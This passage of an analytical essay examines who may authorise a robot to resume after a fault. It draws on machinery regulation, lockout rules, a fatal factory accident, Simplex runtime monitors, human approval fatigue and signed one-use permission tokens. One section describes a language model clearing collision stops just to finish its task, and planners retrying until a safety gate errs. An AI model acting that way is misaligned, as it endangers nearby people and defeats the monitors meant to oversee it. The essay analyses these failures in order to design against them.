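- Dangerous parts move only while the technician keeps acting on the control.
- They move only under reduced-risk conditions, with no hazard from linked sequences.
- Nobody can set them off by touching one of the machine's sensors, deliberately or by accident.

If a machine can't satisfy all four at once, it has to have other protective measures that make the area safe to work in.

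### What a remote supervisor may do

The European Union defines the supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery as a person who watches over the machine from a distance, though not necessarily all the time. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The supervisor must receive enough information for a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, along with alerts about situations that require intervention.

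Through the supervisory function, a supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions must be available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The machine's own control system must keep performing the safety functions when the supervisor gives an order, so a remote start can't override the floor scanner.

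Under these limits, a supervisor in another building could watch the corridor by camera, move the tray robot to the wall and restart it once the glass is gone. The same person could not use the supervisory function to regrip the tray by remote control. The Regulation treats someone who guides a machine by remote control as a *driver*, with separate requirements, including an automatic stop if the driver loses control or the machine receives no validation signal within a set time. A hospital that wants one person to do both jobs would need a robot designed for both.

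The condition about sight is the most demanding. If the camera is dead, a supervisor may not even order the robot to the side of the corridor, even if it is in the way. Someone then has to walk to the robot, which will sometimes be inconvenient, but the alternative is to move a damaged robot without seeing its surroundings. The condition also works only if the picture shows enough. The first clip that reached Cruise's remote centre showed the collision but not where the pedestrian ended up, so in a similar case much would depend on how the Regulation's word "complete" is interpreted.

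The hospital has to decide who on its staff may decide to restart the robot, because the Regulation governs how manufacturers design and build machines. Its definition of an operator doesn't settle the question, since it is broad enough to include whoever cleans the robot or pushes it out of the way. The Regulation does require steps "if necessary" to prevent unauthorised use of the controls of mobile machinery, and it lets a mode selection system reserve certain functions for certain categories of operator. The manufacturer must therefore be able to provide a way to restrict access to the controls.

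### Locks for people inside the machine

A reset button is weak protection for someone with an arm inside a machine, because anybody else can press it. The usual method for such work is *lockout*, in which the worker switches off the energy supply and padlocks the switch. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), from the US federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), sets minimum requirements for servicing and maintenance where an unexpected start or the release of stored energy could injure an employee.

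Before the machine gets its energy back, the employees have to go through these steps:

1. Inspect the area, take away tools and anything else that doesn't belong there, and check that the machine's parts are intact.
2. Check that everyone is in a safe position or has left the area.
3. Remove the locks, each worker taking off their own.
4. Tell the affected employees that the locks are off, before anyone starts the machine.

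If the owner of a lock has gone home, the employer may have someone else remove it, but only under a prepared procedure. The employer has to verify that the owner isn't on the premises, make a reasonable effort to reach them, and make sure they know the lock has been removed before they return to work.

Personal locks make the method strong. Keene State College's lockout procedure requires a unique key for each lock, and when several people work on one machine, they can use a hasp that holds all their locks. If four people enter a robot cell, the switch carries four locks, and the machine stays off until the last person has come out and removed theirs. Each of them can prevent a restart by leaving their lock in place, so a colleague at the control panel can't start the machine by mistake.

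Lockout takes time, which is why people skip it. If a sensor sticks ten times a shift and each full lockout takes five minutes, a crew loses 50 minutes a shift to a fault that takes seconds to fix. OSHA exempts minor servicing during normal production from lockout only if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and other measures protect the worker effectively. The exemption doesn't cover stepping into a robot's reach without such measures, even for a quick job.

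### A death while clearing a sensor fault

On 18 June 2016, the assembly line stopped at the Ajin USA plant in Cusseta, Alabama, which stamped metal parts for Hyundai and Kia cars. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, and three colleagues entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. According to the Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), the robot then restarted abruptly and crushed her. In the Department of Justice's slightly different account, one of several machines in the cell started up while she was troubleshooting, and a robotic arm struck her. She died of her injuries.

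The company pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout standard, and a judge ordered it to pay $1.5 million (Insurance Journal, 2020). Manufacturing Dive, citing the Department of Justice, reports that supervisors were present but nobody had followed the lockout procedure. OSHA cited the company for 51 violations, 48 of them wilful, and an independent review commission affirmed the citations (Department of Labor, 2023).

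Clearing a sensor fault is particularly dangerous because the repair can send the signal that restarts the machine. A line that has paused for a missing part may still be in automatic mode, with no latched stop. If somebody straightens the sensor or brushes it with a sleeve, the controller registers the part as present and begins the next step. This is a general hazard, not a finding about the Ajin robot, and it explains why European law singles out accidental action on sensors when people work inside a machine. Lockout prevents a restart even when nobody knows what could trigger it.

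Counts of robot accidents are consistent with this, although they don't measure how dangerous clearing a fault is compared with other work. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching official records for keywords. In 78% of them, a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, and many of those deaths happened during maintenance. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in employers' severe injury reports to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly to legs and feet.

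Both numbers are small for a country with hundreds of thousands of robots, but both are probably too low. A keyword search misses any report in which the writer called the robot a machine, and the severe injury reports don't cover every American workplace. Neither study relates its count to the hours people spend inside robot cells. Maintenance takes up a small share of working time, so its prominence among the deaths suggests a high risk per hour, but nobody can calculate that risk without knowing the hours.

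### What three makers let software clear

A robot's controller stops the arm when it detects a collision or an exceeded limit, then waits until someone or something clears the fault. Many faults are cleared without a reset button. Makers differ in how much of this process they leave to software. The comparison below covers Universal Robots' arms, Franka's research arm, and Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot.

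| | What software can clear | What needs a person | The maker's limit or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots | Protective stops, through a network interface | A pressed emergency stop button | No clearing in the first five seconds after the stop |
| Franka | Errors and reflex stops, such as those after a collision, through the programming library | A pressed stop switch | The sample programs warn that the robot will move and tell the user to keep the stop button at hand |
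| Spot | Behaviour faults that the robot reports as clearable, for example after a fall | Hardware faults that need a repair, and the motor lockout button on the robot | People should keep about two metres away while the robot is operating |

All three makers apply roughly the same rule. Software can clear a stop that the controller imposed on itself, but not one that a person imposed by pressing a physical button. This matches the emergency-stop rule and is easy to defend, because the person may have pressed the button for a reason that no sensor detected.

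On all three robots, clearing a fault and ordering the next movement are separate commands. If a Universal Robots arm has a more serious fault in its safety system, software can restart that system, but the arm stays powered off until it receives another command. Likewise, clearing the fault from a fall doesn't make Spot get up.

Universal Robots also lets customers choose how an arm restarts after an external safeguard stops it, and its manuals make the same distinction as the table of restarts above. Customers can set the arm to resume automatically when the safeguard signal returns, for instance when somebody closes a door. The company warns against this setting wherever a person could restore the signal from inside the protected area, such as by walking through the door and shutting it behind them. With a light curtain, it requires a reset button outside the area.

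The five-second delay on the Universal Robots arms gives a person a moment to read the message before dismissing it. It does little to restrain software, which can wait five seconds and try again, and so could clear up to 12 stops a minute.

None of the clearing commands checks the state of the task. After a collision, the controller can confirm that its motors and limits are in order, and it will then accept new movements whether the tray holds 12 vials or none.

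### When the task program can clear its own faults

The separation of reset and start assumes two decisions. If the task program can issue both commands, it can send them a few milliseconds apart, so they are formally separate but nobody has checked the scene between them. The program may also still be using the scene model that caused the collision.

Suppose the tray robot's arm presses a nurse's hand against a door frame. The controller detects the force and stops the arm. A program then automatically clears the fault and resumes the same movement, which presses the hand again. Each stop works as intended, but the nurse is still injured. Engineers usually write this kind of retry loop to save time in the laboratory, where they would otherwise have to walk over to the robot each time it stopped for a trivial reason.

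The problem is harder to spot when a language model writes or runs the task program, as in some of the recovery systems described earlier. If the model can call the clearing command, it may do so simply because that removes the obstacle to finishing the task. An instruction not to clear collisions would help, but it would still leave the decision to the model, whose judgment is in doubt.

Letting software clear faults is still reasonable in some settings. A robot that stacks rings inside a closed enclosure can retry all night, since the worst result is a bent peg. The enclosure door must have its own interlock, wired to a safety controller that the task program can't reach. Opening the door stops the robot, and only a manual reset outside the enclosure allows it to start again. The program can clear missed grasps repeatedly without weakening that protection.

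When a robot works near people, a better design moves the clearing command from the task program to a small separate component. The program can request that this component clear a fault, but has no other route to the controller. The component checks the type of fault, its own count of how often the fault has happened, and whether a new measurement from another sensor supports moving. It refers any contact with something unidentified to a person.

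A customer who adds automatic clearing to a finished robot may also take on legal duties. The European Union defines a *substantial modification* as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. A ten-line script could qualify if it lets an arm restart next to people and the hospital needs a new scanner to make this safe. The same script probably would not qualify inside a locked enclosure, because the existing door interlock already covers the hazard.

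## Who should decide that the robot may continue

A separate component for clearing faults stops the task program from restarting the arm unchecked, but somebody still has to choose what that component accepts as permission. It could be another program's output, a click in a control room, or confirmation from a technician standing beside the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns the decision to the deployment layer, but each of the four main arguments for this supports only a narrower claim.

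### The case for an outside decision

**The estimate that failed may also judge the repair.** If a knocked camera makes a tilted tray look level, the robot can tilt the tray, check it and approve the result, all with the same error. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, derive a limit for this problem. They study a *gate*, a program that admits or rejects the actions an unverified component proposes. Suppose two situations call for opposite decisions, such as 12 intact vials and 12 vials of which one has a crack on the side facing away from the camera. Then

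*ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1*

*ᾱ* is the highest risk of admitting something unsafe, *β* is the tolerated chance of refusing something safe, and *δ* measures how much the sensor data differ between the two situations, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (impossible to confuse). If the sensors cannot detect the crack, *δ* is 0, and a gate that lets through 90% of the good trays will also let through at least 90% of the cracked ones.

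The limit applies to any decision made from those data, including one made by a person who gets only the robot's pictures. A new measurement can help because it changes *δ*. The argument is therefore a stronger case for independent evidence than for an independent judge. The argument doesn't apply to every fault. If a parked trolley blocks the corridor, nothing is wrong with the robot's estimate, and its scanner can detect when the trolley has gone.

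**A system built to finish tasks may favour continuing, even without anything like a motive.** Many planners respond to a rejection by proposing something else, and every new proposal gives the gate another chance to make a mistake. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after 50.

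The proposed remedy is for the gate to compute the full set of permitted actions without relying on the planner's input, and to limit the chance that this set contains an unsafe action. Retrying then doesn't make the planner more likely to get an unsafe action approved, provided it has no other route to the motors. The result is mathematical, comes from an early draft, and assumes that engineers have already established a safe fallback.

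An outside party can also be inclined to let the robot continue, for other reasons. A hospital that is short of porters needs its robot moving, and a fleet company may judge its operators by how long robots stand idle. Taking the decision away from the planner removes the retry loop but not this pressure to resume.

The robot's sensors can't detect everything it needs to know about people, other work and permissions. For example, they can't detect that the ward has borrowed vials from another hospital, or that a cleaner is about to wash the corridor floor. Other hospital systems could send the robot such facts, so this argument weakens as a hospital connects more of its systems. But some of the missing information depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. No system can tell the robot whether patients may receive vials that have been in a collision until a pharmacist decides.

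**An identifiable person must be accountable for every restart.** If a restarted robot injures a visitor, the hospital has to be able to find out who allowed the restart, and nobody can discipline a learned model. The accountable person doesn't have to approve each restart individually. For example, a head of pharmacy who signs a rule for restarting after a tray slips can answer for every restart under that rule.

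The person named to authorise a restart also needs the means to judge it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for human control that is "effective rather than nominal", because an operator without the necessary information, training, access or time offers little protection. For example, an operator with ten seconds and one blurred picture couldn't judge whether the robot should restart, but would still take the blame for the decision.

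Together, the arguments justify barring the task model from approving its own restart, but they don't show that a human has to approve it.

### Objections to asking somebody else

Waiting for permission can be more dangerous than moving, for example when a robot is holding a patient halfway between a bed and a wheelchair. Requiring permission only for the return to normal work, and not for movements that reduce danger, avoids most of this problem. But sometimes the safest movement also completes the task, as when the patient is already above the wheelchair and the robot only has to lower them into it. Before the lift begins, someone must have authorised the robot to finish such a movement.

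The software that grants permission can also fail. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate software layer that authorises and supervises everything a robot does. If the layer crashes, the design halts all actions by default, and the researchers concede that halting could cause failures in time-critical work. For a robot that holds up a person, the default would have to be a controlled movement to a supported position.

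Another objection is that a remote person may see only what the robot's sensors show. The limit from Wan and colleagues makes this a serious problem, since human judgement can't recover information missing from the pictures. But a remote operator can phone the ward, look through a corridor camera or send a technician. An operator who can only approve or refuse can do much less about their doubts.

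Many robots would be useless if they had to ask a person for permission to continue after every dropped object. If a laundry robot drops 30 items in an eight-hour shift and each request takes four minutes to answer, it spends two hours waiting. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences for robots that predict the effects of their actions, points out that frequent unnecessary stops don't resolve the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

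Delay is a good objection to asking people to decide, but a weak one to letting outside software decide. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, the two checks before each action together took at most 0.72 microseconds in 99% of cases. They expect message passing on a real robot to add roughly 100 to 500 microseconds per call, which is still far too little to noticeably delay a chore such as laundry.

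### Approval by habit

People who receive many harmless requests may stop examining them. Suppose a supervisor reviews 200 restart requests a week and, as in the earlier example of an imperfect check, 1 in 39 starts from a bad state, which is about five a week. A careful supervisor who spots four of them and refuses nothing else approves 196 requests. One who approves all 200 is still right more than 97% of the time. The two records look nearly the same, and the careless supervisor gets little feedback that would break the habit.

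There is little evidence on how well people perform in this role. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for tests of how quickly and how well people take over under realistic workload, and lists the conditions for effective human authority as an open research problem. Qin and colleagues tested whether their software blocks risky actions that lack human approval, and it blocked all of them. But they generated the approvals at random, so the test did not measure how well people judge, which they leave to a future user study.

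After the Cruise collision, Remote Assistance reportedly thought the impact was minor, but poor information could explain that misjudgement just as well as habit.

A hospital could measure how often staff approve requests without looking by occasionally inserting staged requests that should be refused. It could also replace the single "approve" button with a question that staff must look to answer, such as how many vials are upright. Sending fewer requests probably helps most, particularly where one person supervises many machines, as in a robotaxi fleet.

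### Comparing the candidates

| Who or what decides | Information available | Main weakness | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model | The plan and the robot's own view of the scene | May repeat the error that caused the fault | Ask for permission and propose a recovery |
| Independent on-board monitor | Fresh measurements, within a fraction of a second | Covers only conditions that its designers anticipated | Approve restarts after faults with a tested check |
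| Fleet software | Orders, maintenance records and faults on other robots | Needs a connection, and one bad rule affects every robot | Confirm that the job is still wanted, and spot recurring faults |
| Remote operator | Pictures, messages and knowledge of the site | May be busy, and often depends on the robot's cameras | Judge unusual scenes that the pictures show well enough |
| Person on site | The robot, its load and the floor, from any angle | Takes time to arrive, and may lack authority over the task | Check for injuries, damage and anything in a blind spot |

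No single person or system can settle every question about the tray. A technician can confirm that nobody is under the robot, but only a pharmacist can accept the vials, and the fleet software may be the first to receive notice that an order was cancelled. Each should be able to block the restart on matters they can judge, but none should be able to give approval for the others, so a technician's confirmation that the floor is clear doesn't count as approval of the medicine.

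Requiring all of them after every fault would bring back the problem with the laundry robot, so much depends on how many cases the on-board monitor can handle alone.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-developed model for such a monitor is the *Simplex architecture*, in which simple, verified software protects a machine from complex, unverified software. *S3A* (2012), a proposal for protecting control systems against malware, lists pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars among its applications. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, still builds on the architecture because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

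Simplex has three parts. An unverified *advanced controller*, which could be a learned model, normally runs the machine. A *baseline controller* does less but has a safety proof. A *decision module* chooses which of the two is in control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a review of these methods, allows the advanced controller to be a human pilot, in which case the decision module can take control away from a person.

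The decision module must switch to the baseline controller while there is still enough margin for that controller to keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety limits, and *recoverable* if the baseline controller can also keep the machine within those limits from then on. If a robot is driving towards a wall 20 centimetres away and needs 50 centimetres to brake, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable.

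### Giving control back

Returning control to the advanced controller needs its own rule. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds logic for switching back, which it says the original architecture lacked. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses one condition for taking control away and another for giving it back. If both conditions had the same threshold, the robot could cross it repeatedly and switch rapidly between controllers.

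*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for safe robots, avoids rapid switching by returning control to the advanced controller only in a smaller and safer region. Suppose a robot can move at up to 1 metre per second and its decision module checks every half second. SOTER takes control away when the robot could leave the safe region within two checking intervals, which here is one second, so the threshold is 1 metre from the edge. A designer might then return control only at 1.5 metres or more from the edge. Even if the advanced controller drives straight at the edge, the robot is still 1 metre away at the next check, so control doesn't switch back at once.

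A larger gap between the thresholds reduces switching but keeps the slower baseline controller in use for longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a safe switching rule also depends on how well engineers can describe the region from which the baseline controller can recover.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a *dwell time*, a minimum time that the robot must spend under the baseline controller. The robot has to settle before control returns, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable by itself. A dwell time depends on how long the robot takes to stabilise, unlike the fixed five-second delay on Universal Robots' arms.

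Switching safely between controllers doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish its task. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) observes that a learned action can undo progress before the recovery controller takes over. The robot could then alternate between the two controllers without finishing, so the monitor should count the switches.

### What a monitor can and can't approve

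Simplex is a working example of authority outside the task model. It returns control to the learned controller without human approval, but the learned controller doesn't authorise its own return. This supports the claim in the July survey, provided that "outside" requires only a separate decision, not a separate location.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the baseline controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects against faults in the advanced controller but not against a crash of the computer that all three share. *S3A* therefore puts the decision module and the baseline controller on a separate chip, although both chips could still depend on the same camera.

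Some checks between a model and a robot do not provide this kind of guarantee. *PIER* (2026) describes an interface that requires specified visual evidence before a manipulation step and records the reason for each decision. The interface has no verified backup controller and proves nothing about how the robot moves, and its developers warn against treating its checks as runtime-assurance guarantees. These records can still help the person who approves the restart.

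Simplex's main limitation for resuming a task is that it checks only physical safety. The tray robot could pass these checks with an empty gripper. A monitor that approves restarts must also check the task preconditions from the continuation condition, which are usually harder to verify than a distance from a wall.

### Levels T3 and T4

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the deployment layer the authority to resume operation, which appears to conflict with its descriptions of levels T3 and T4. At T3, a robot may run a complete task loop by itself, including recovery from specified deviations. At T4, it handles a defined set of foreseeable failures without depending on an immediate human response. If the robot recovers and continues on its own, the deployment layer seems to have nothing to authorise.

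The conflict goes away if the deployment layer can give permission before the fault happens. Each level applies to a particular system, task, environment and authority structure, and the phrase "specified deviations" implies that somebody has specified them. The survey's example of T3 is a warehouse robot that picks and places tested kinds of objects in tested workspaces. It could be allowed to regrasp a dropped box of a tested kind, but would have to ask about an untested one. At T4 it could handle more failures before anyone responds, but still only specified ones.

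Software can then renew the robot's authority after each fault by checking that the fault and the current conditions fall within the standing permission. This interpretation makes both passages consistent, although the survey doesn't state it or use the term "standing permission".

Requiring the deployment layer to approve a restart under a standing permission makes a practical difference only if the approving component has its own evidence, can refuse, and follows rules that the task model can't change. Otherwise, a manufacturer could add a one-line program that approves every request and call it the deployment layer, which would in effect let the robot decide.

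### Which faults a standing permission could cover

A fault is a good candidate if a tested check can recognise it, the recovery can't cause serious or irreversible harm, and something the fault did not disturb can confirm the result. No outside decision should be missing either. These criteria follow from the arguments above, not from an established standard. On the tray robot, they would sort the faults roughly like this:

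| Fault | Covered in advance? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| A trolley blocks the route, and the robot stops without touching it | Yes | The scanner can confirm that the route is clear, and the load is undisturbed |
| The tray slips slightly and all the vials stay upright | Yes, for a limited number of attempts | A second sensor confirms the new grip |
| The radio link drops for a few seconds | Usually | The robot is in a safe place, and the order is confirmed again after reconnection |
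| The robot touches something it can't identify | No | The object could be a person |
| A vial breaks | No | Somebody has to clear the glass and decide about the order |
| The collision moves the camera | No | Recalibration could hide a loose mount, so a technician should inspect it |
| An update installs during the stop | No | The permission covered the tested version |
| Somebody presses the emergency stop | No | A person has to release it, as the rules on manual reset require |

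The same fault can require a person's approval in one setting but not in another. A laundry robot may keep trying to pick up a dropped towel indefinitely, but a robot that drops a scalpel should stop and ask, even if the scalpel is no harder to grasp.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, argues that when the learned policy, the monitor or the backup controller changes, all three need to be checked together for detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still feasible. Permission to continue that was based on earlier tests should therefore lapse when any of the three changes, even if the update appears to improve the robot.

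The paper also warns that frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. The rule is probably working as intended if the tray robot uses its permission for slipped trays once a week, but the gripper needs attention if the robot uses that permission on every delivery, even if every recovery succeeds. Fleet software is well suited to detecting this because it can compare many robots.

### A simulation of outside control

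Qin and colleagues' simulation, published in April, is the most direct test of putting such decisions in a separate layer. Their layer checks each proposed action against its permissions and current rules, monitors the action while it runs, chooses a recovery if something goes wrong, and can require human approval. The task software can propose actions but can't send them directly to the robot.

The study simulated a UR5e arm on a mobile base and ran 1,000 randomised trials per condition, in five sets of 200. Half the trials included an attempted unauthorised action. In the other half, something went wrong after an allowed action had begun, such as too much force, too many retries or a person coming too close. A separate experiment covered recoverable failures, including missed grasps and blocked paths.

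The five comparison systems ranged from one with no supervision to one with safety checks inside each skill. Two of them imitate the published designs AutoRT, which screens proposed tasks against a written "robot constitution", and RoboGuard, which checks plans in two stages.

| System | Unauthorised actions blocked | Unsafe continuation after a violation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
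| No supervision | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before each action | 59.5% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Separate governance layer | 96.2% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

Qin and colleagues found that screening actions beforehand worked equally well with or without the rest of the layer. The improvement came from monitoring the robot while it acted and from organised recovery. The rate of unsafe continuation returned to 100% when they removed the monitor, and successful recovery fell from 93.0% to 31.1% when they removed the recovery manager.

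These figures are weaker evidence for the authority claim than they look. Four of the five comparison systems have no monitoring during execution, so they couldn't have detected a violation that began after the action started, and their 100% rate of unsafe continuation follows from the design of the comparison. The fairest comparison is with checks inside each skill, where unsafe continuation was 64.9%, but that doesn't isolate the effect of who decides, because the systems also differ in what they monitor and how they recover.

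The watcher detects a violation by a random draw, with a probability that Qin and colleagues set for each environment, rather than by interpreting real sensor data. Raising that probability from 0 to 1 raised detection from 0% to 96.4% and cut unsafe continuation from 79.6% to 0%. The chosen probability therefore largely determines the result, and a real monitor would have to achieve its detection rate from sensor data.

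In that test, a watcher with a setting of 0 detects nothing, so it should give the same 100% unsafe continuation as removing the watcher, but the recorded figure was 79.6%. About a fifth of the violations apparently ended for a reason other than detection. Part of the reported fall from 100% to 22.2% may therefore come from how the simulation handles or counts violations.

The layer detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it checked for people only in the environment meant to be shared with them. Qin and colleagues say that this environment made up roughly a third of the trials, but they also say that they chose equally among four environments, which would make it a quarter. Depending on which is right, the layer caught about three-quarters or nearly all of the cases in that environment. But a person can also enter an area that the settings describe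 as empty, and the simulated layer would not detect them there.

In Qin and colleagues' simulation, returning the robot to an earlier safe state succeeded in only 53.3% of attempts, partly because some actions can't be undone. They tested nothing on a physical robot, and they rebuilt the AutoRT and RoboGuard designs because the original code isn't public. They also didn't measure whether the system was right to let a robot resume. The results are good evidence for continuing supervision after an action starts, but they don't show whether a monitor, an operator or a person on site should decide that the robot may continue.

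A separate layer that approves actions doesn't suit every robot. It is too slow for control loops that run in under a millisecond, and a learned model that turns images directly into continuous movement may produce no distinct actions to approve. For such a model, the layer could instead limit speed or workspace, or approve whole steps such as "place the tray".

### Where to turn when the robot can't recover

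A robot that reaches the end of its standing permission needs a defined place to send its request. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, proposes a sequence of steps. The robot first tries to recover within its own limits on time and attempts, then asks another robot for help. If that fails, fleet software assesses whether to give the task to a different robot, and after that the request goes to a human supervisor.

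In one worked example, the gripper of a heavy-transport robot degrades while it carries a load. The robot reaches its limit of two attempts and 30 seconds. No other robot has the right capability, and the fleet software can't reassign the task, so a human supervisor takes over. Reassignment also requires a defined point from which another robot can continue, similar to a restart state in a factory.

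The order is efficient when the robot merely lacks the ability to continue. After contact with a person, the fault should go straight to a human, because two local attempts and a search for another robot would delay the one check that matters. The tray robot has only five minutes to recover and get permission to continue, so it should alert the technician while it tries its first recovery.

Qin and colleagues tested this design against comparison systems they built themselves, using a simulator that models messages and decisions but not physical movement. They report that the design resolves more failures at the lowest possible level, but the test measured coordination and did not check whether robots resumed safely.

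Their most useful principle is that "a failure does not create new authority", which doesn't depend on the simulator. If the tray robot isn't allowed to enter an isolation ward, it still isn't allowed to take a shortcut through one when a corridor is blocked. A technician who wasn't allowed to change a ward's order before the collision isn't allowed to change it afterwards, even if reducing it to 11 vials would get the robot moving.

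The same principle applies when robots help each other. Qin and colleagues separate the right to ask from the right to command, so a robot asked to carry the tray still follows its own rules and may refuse. If it accepts and then asks a third robot to open a door, the robot that made the original request gains no authority over the third.

They allow one request to override another robot's schedule, in some cases only in an emergency, but somebody must have granted that power beforehand. A hospital that wants its robot to cross a restricted area during a fire alarm must therefore authorise this in advance.

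## Writing the permission to resume: request, conditions, expiry and record

A technician who calls "carry on" down the corridor has given the tray robot permission of a sort. But nobody can establish later whether this covered the vials as well as the floor, or whether it still applied when the robot set off ten minutes afterwards. A written exchange settles these points before the robot moves:

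1. The robot stays in its latched stop while a component outside the task model assembles a request from recorded measurements.
2. The component sends the request to whoever has authority over each open question, with the latest time at which an answer is still useful.
3. Each recipient answers.
4. The component that guards the motors checks that the answer is genuine, in date, unused, and meant for this robot and task.
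5. It measures again the conditions on which the answer depends.
6. It marks the permission as used, starts the robot and records the result.

In the last step, the computer has to mark the permission as used before the robot moves. If the robot started first and the computer crashed before marking the permission, the computer could use it again after restarting. When the permission is marked first, the worst result of a crash is that somebody has to approve a second request.

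### The contents of a request

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that when a person takes over from a robot, the robot should communicate its current state, the hazard, the active task, its own limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. A request to resume needs all of this, plus evidence that the recovery worked.

In the tray example, the vials left the cold store at 14:00. At 14:06, five minutes remained for recovery and permission together. Recovery took two of them, so the request goes out at 14:08. With some invented details, it might look like this:

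| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Robot and task | Tray robot 3, software 5.2; deliver 12 vials to the ward's refrigerated cabinet |
| Fault | Contact with a trolley; protective stop, still latched |
| Cause | The trolley's shelf stuck out above the floor scanner's beam |
| Restored | Route clear, floor swept, tray level and in the gripper, camera aligned |
| Evidence | The technician looked all round the robot and found nobody hurt; the wrist sensor shows the weight of a tray with 11 vials; the camera sees its reference marker in the right place |
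| Not restored | The twelfth vial, which fell on the floor |
| Unknown | Whether the impact damaged any of the other 11 vials |
| Options | Deliver 11 vials now and the twelfth later, or discard them all and send a new tray |
| Time left | The carry must start by 14:11 |

The cause helps the recipient judge whether the fault could happen again. Another trolley with an overhanging shelf would be just as hard for the scanner to detect, so clearing this one does not make the rest of the route safe. If nobody knows the cause, the requester should state that and give only the trigger.

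Unknowns are easy to leave out, because the form's designers may not have thought of them. Software can catch some by listing every fact in the continuation condition that has no recent measurement. This would flag the state of the vials, but not a condition that nobody wrote down, so the form also needs a space for the technician's concerns.

The task model should not write the request by itself. A language model could write a fluent paragraph that makes continuing sound sensible, and a busy pharmacist might approve it without looking at the evidence. The model can propose an option if the form labels it as a proposal and takes the measurements directly from the log.

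### Five possible answers

| Answer | Effect | On the tray robot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The robot may continue as requested | It delivers the 11 vials |
| Allow with limits | The robot may continue under added restrictions | It delivers them with the technician walking ahead |
| Deny | The robot stays stopped, but may send a new request with new evidence | The pharmacist wants somebody to inspect the vials first |
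| Pass upward | Somebody with more authority or knowledge must answer | The technician leaves the vials to the pharmacist |
| End the task | Nobody may resume this task | The pharmacist orders a new tray |

Ending the task has to be separate from denying the request, because otherwise the robot could keep requesting permission to resume a delivery that nobody wants. The robot is still holding a tray when its task ends, so it needs a new, smaller task, such as putting the tray on a bench.

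Passing the request upward doesn't extend the deadline. If the technician spends two minutes trying to reach the pharmacist, one minute remains for the answer. No answer by the deadline counts as a denial, because otherwise a broken telephone could lead to a restart that nobody approved.

Limits can also bring the deadline forward. If the recipient told the robot to drive a fifth more slowly, the two-and-a-half-minute carry would take about 38 seconds longer and would have to start by about 14:10:22. At half speed, it would have to start by 14:08:30, probably before anybody had finished reading the request. The software should therefore recalculate the deadline whenever somebody adds a limit. Here, it is better to have the technician walk ahead, because this deals with overhanging shelves without slowing the robot much.

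### A signed permission that works once

*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol from June for how AI agents should operate laboratory instruments, offers a good technical model for the permission to resume. It sorts operations into four safety classes. Emergency stops are always available, and routine reversible operations need no approval. Operations that are costly, hard to reverse or use up an irreplaceable sample need either a fresh approval or a standing one. Hazardous operations, which include robots acting near people, need a fresh approval from a designated safety authority and confirmation that the instrument's interlocks are in order.

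To carry out a hazardous operation, the AI agent submits the task with all its settings. The software in front of the instrument holds the task and requests authorisation. A person sees the settings in readable form, along with the side effects and the type of hazard, and signs a *token*, a short digital record of the approval. The agent passes the token to the instrument's software, which checks it and runs the task. The digital signature lets the instrument's software detect any change the agent makes to the token.

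The token contains a *hash*, which is a number calculated from the exact settings, the instrument and the type of operation. Changing any of these produces a different number, so an agent can't obtain approval for a gentle operation and use it for a harsher one. The token also contains a unique number, which the instrument's software stores once the token has been used. If the same token arrives again before it expires, the software rejects it.

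Zhu and colleagues designed the token to authorise new tasks, and it needs some additions before it can authorise a robot to resume one:

| What the permission is tied to | In a LAP token | In the permission for the tray robot |
|---|---|---|
| One use | A unique number | A unique number |
| Robot | The instrument's identifier | Tray robot 3 with software 5.2 and its present gripper |
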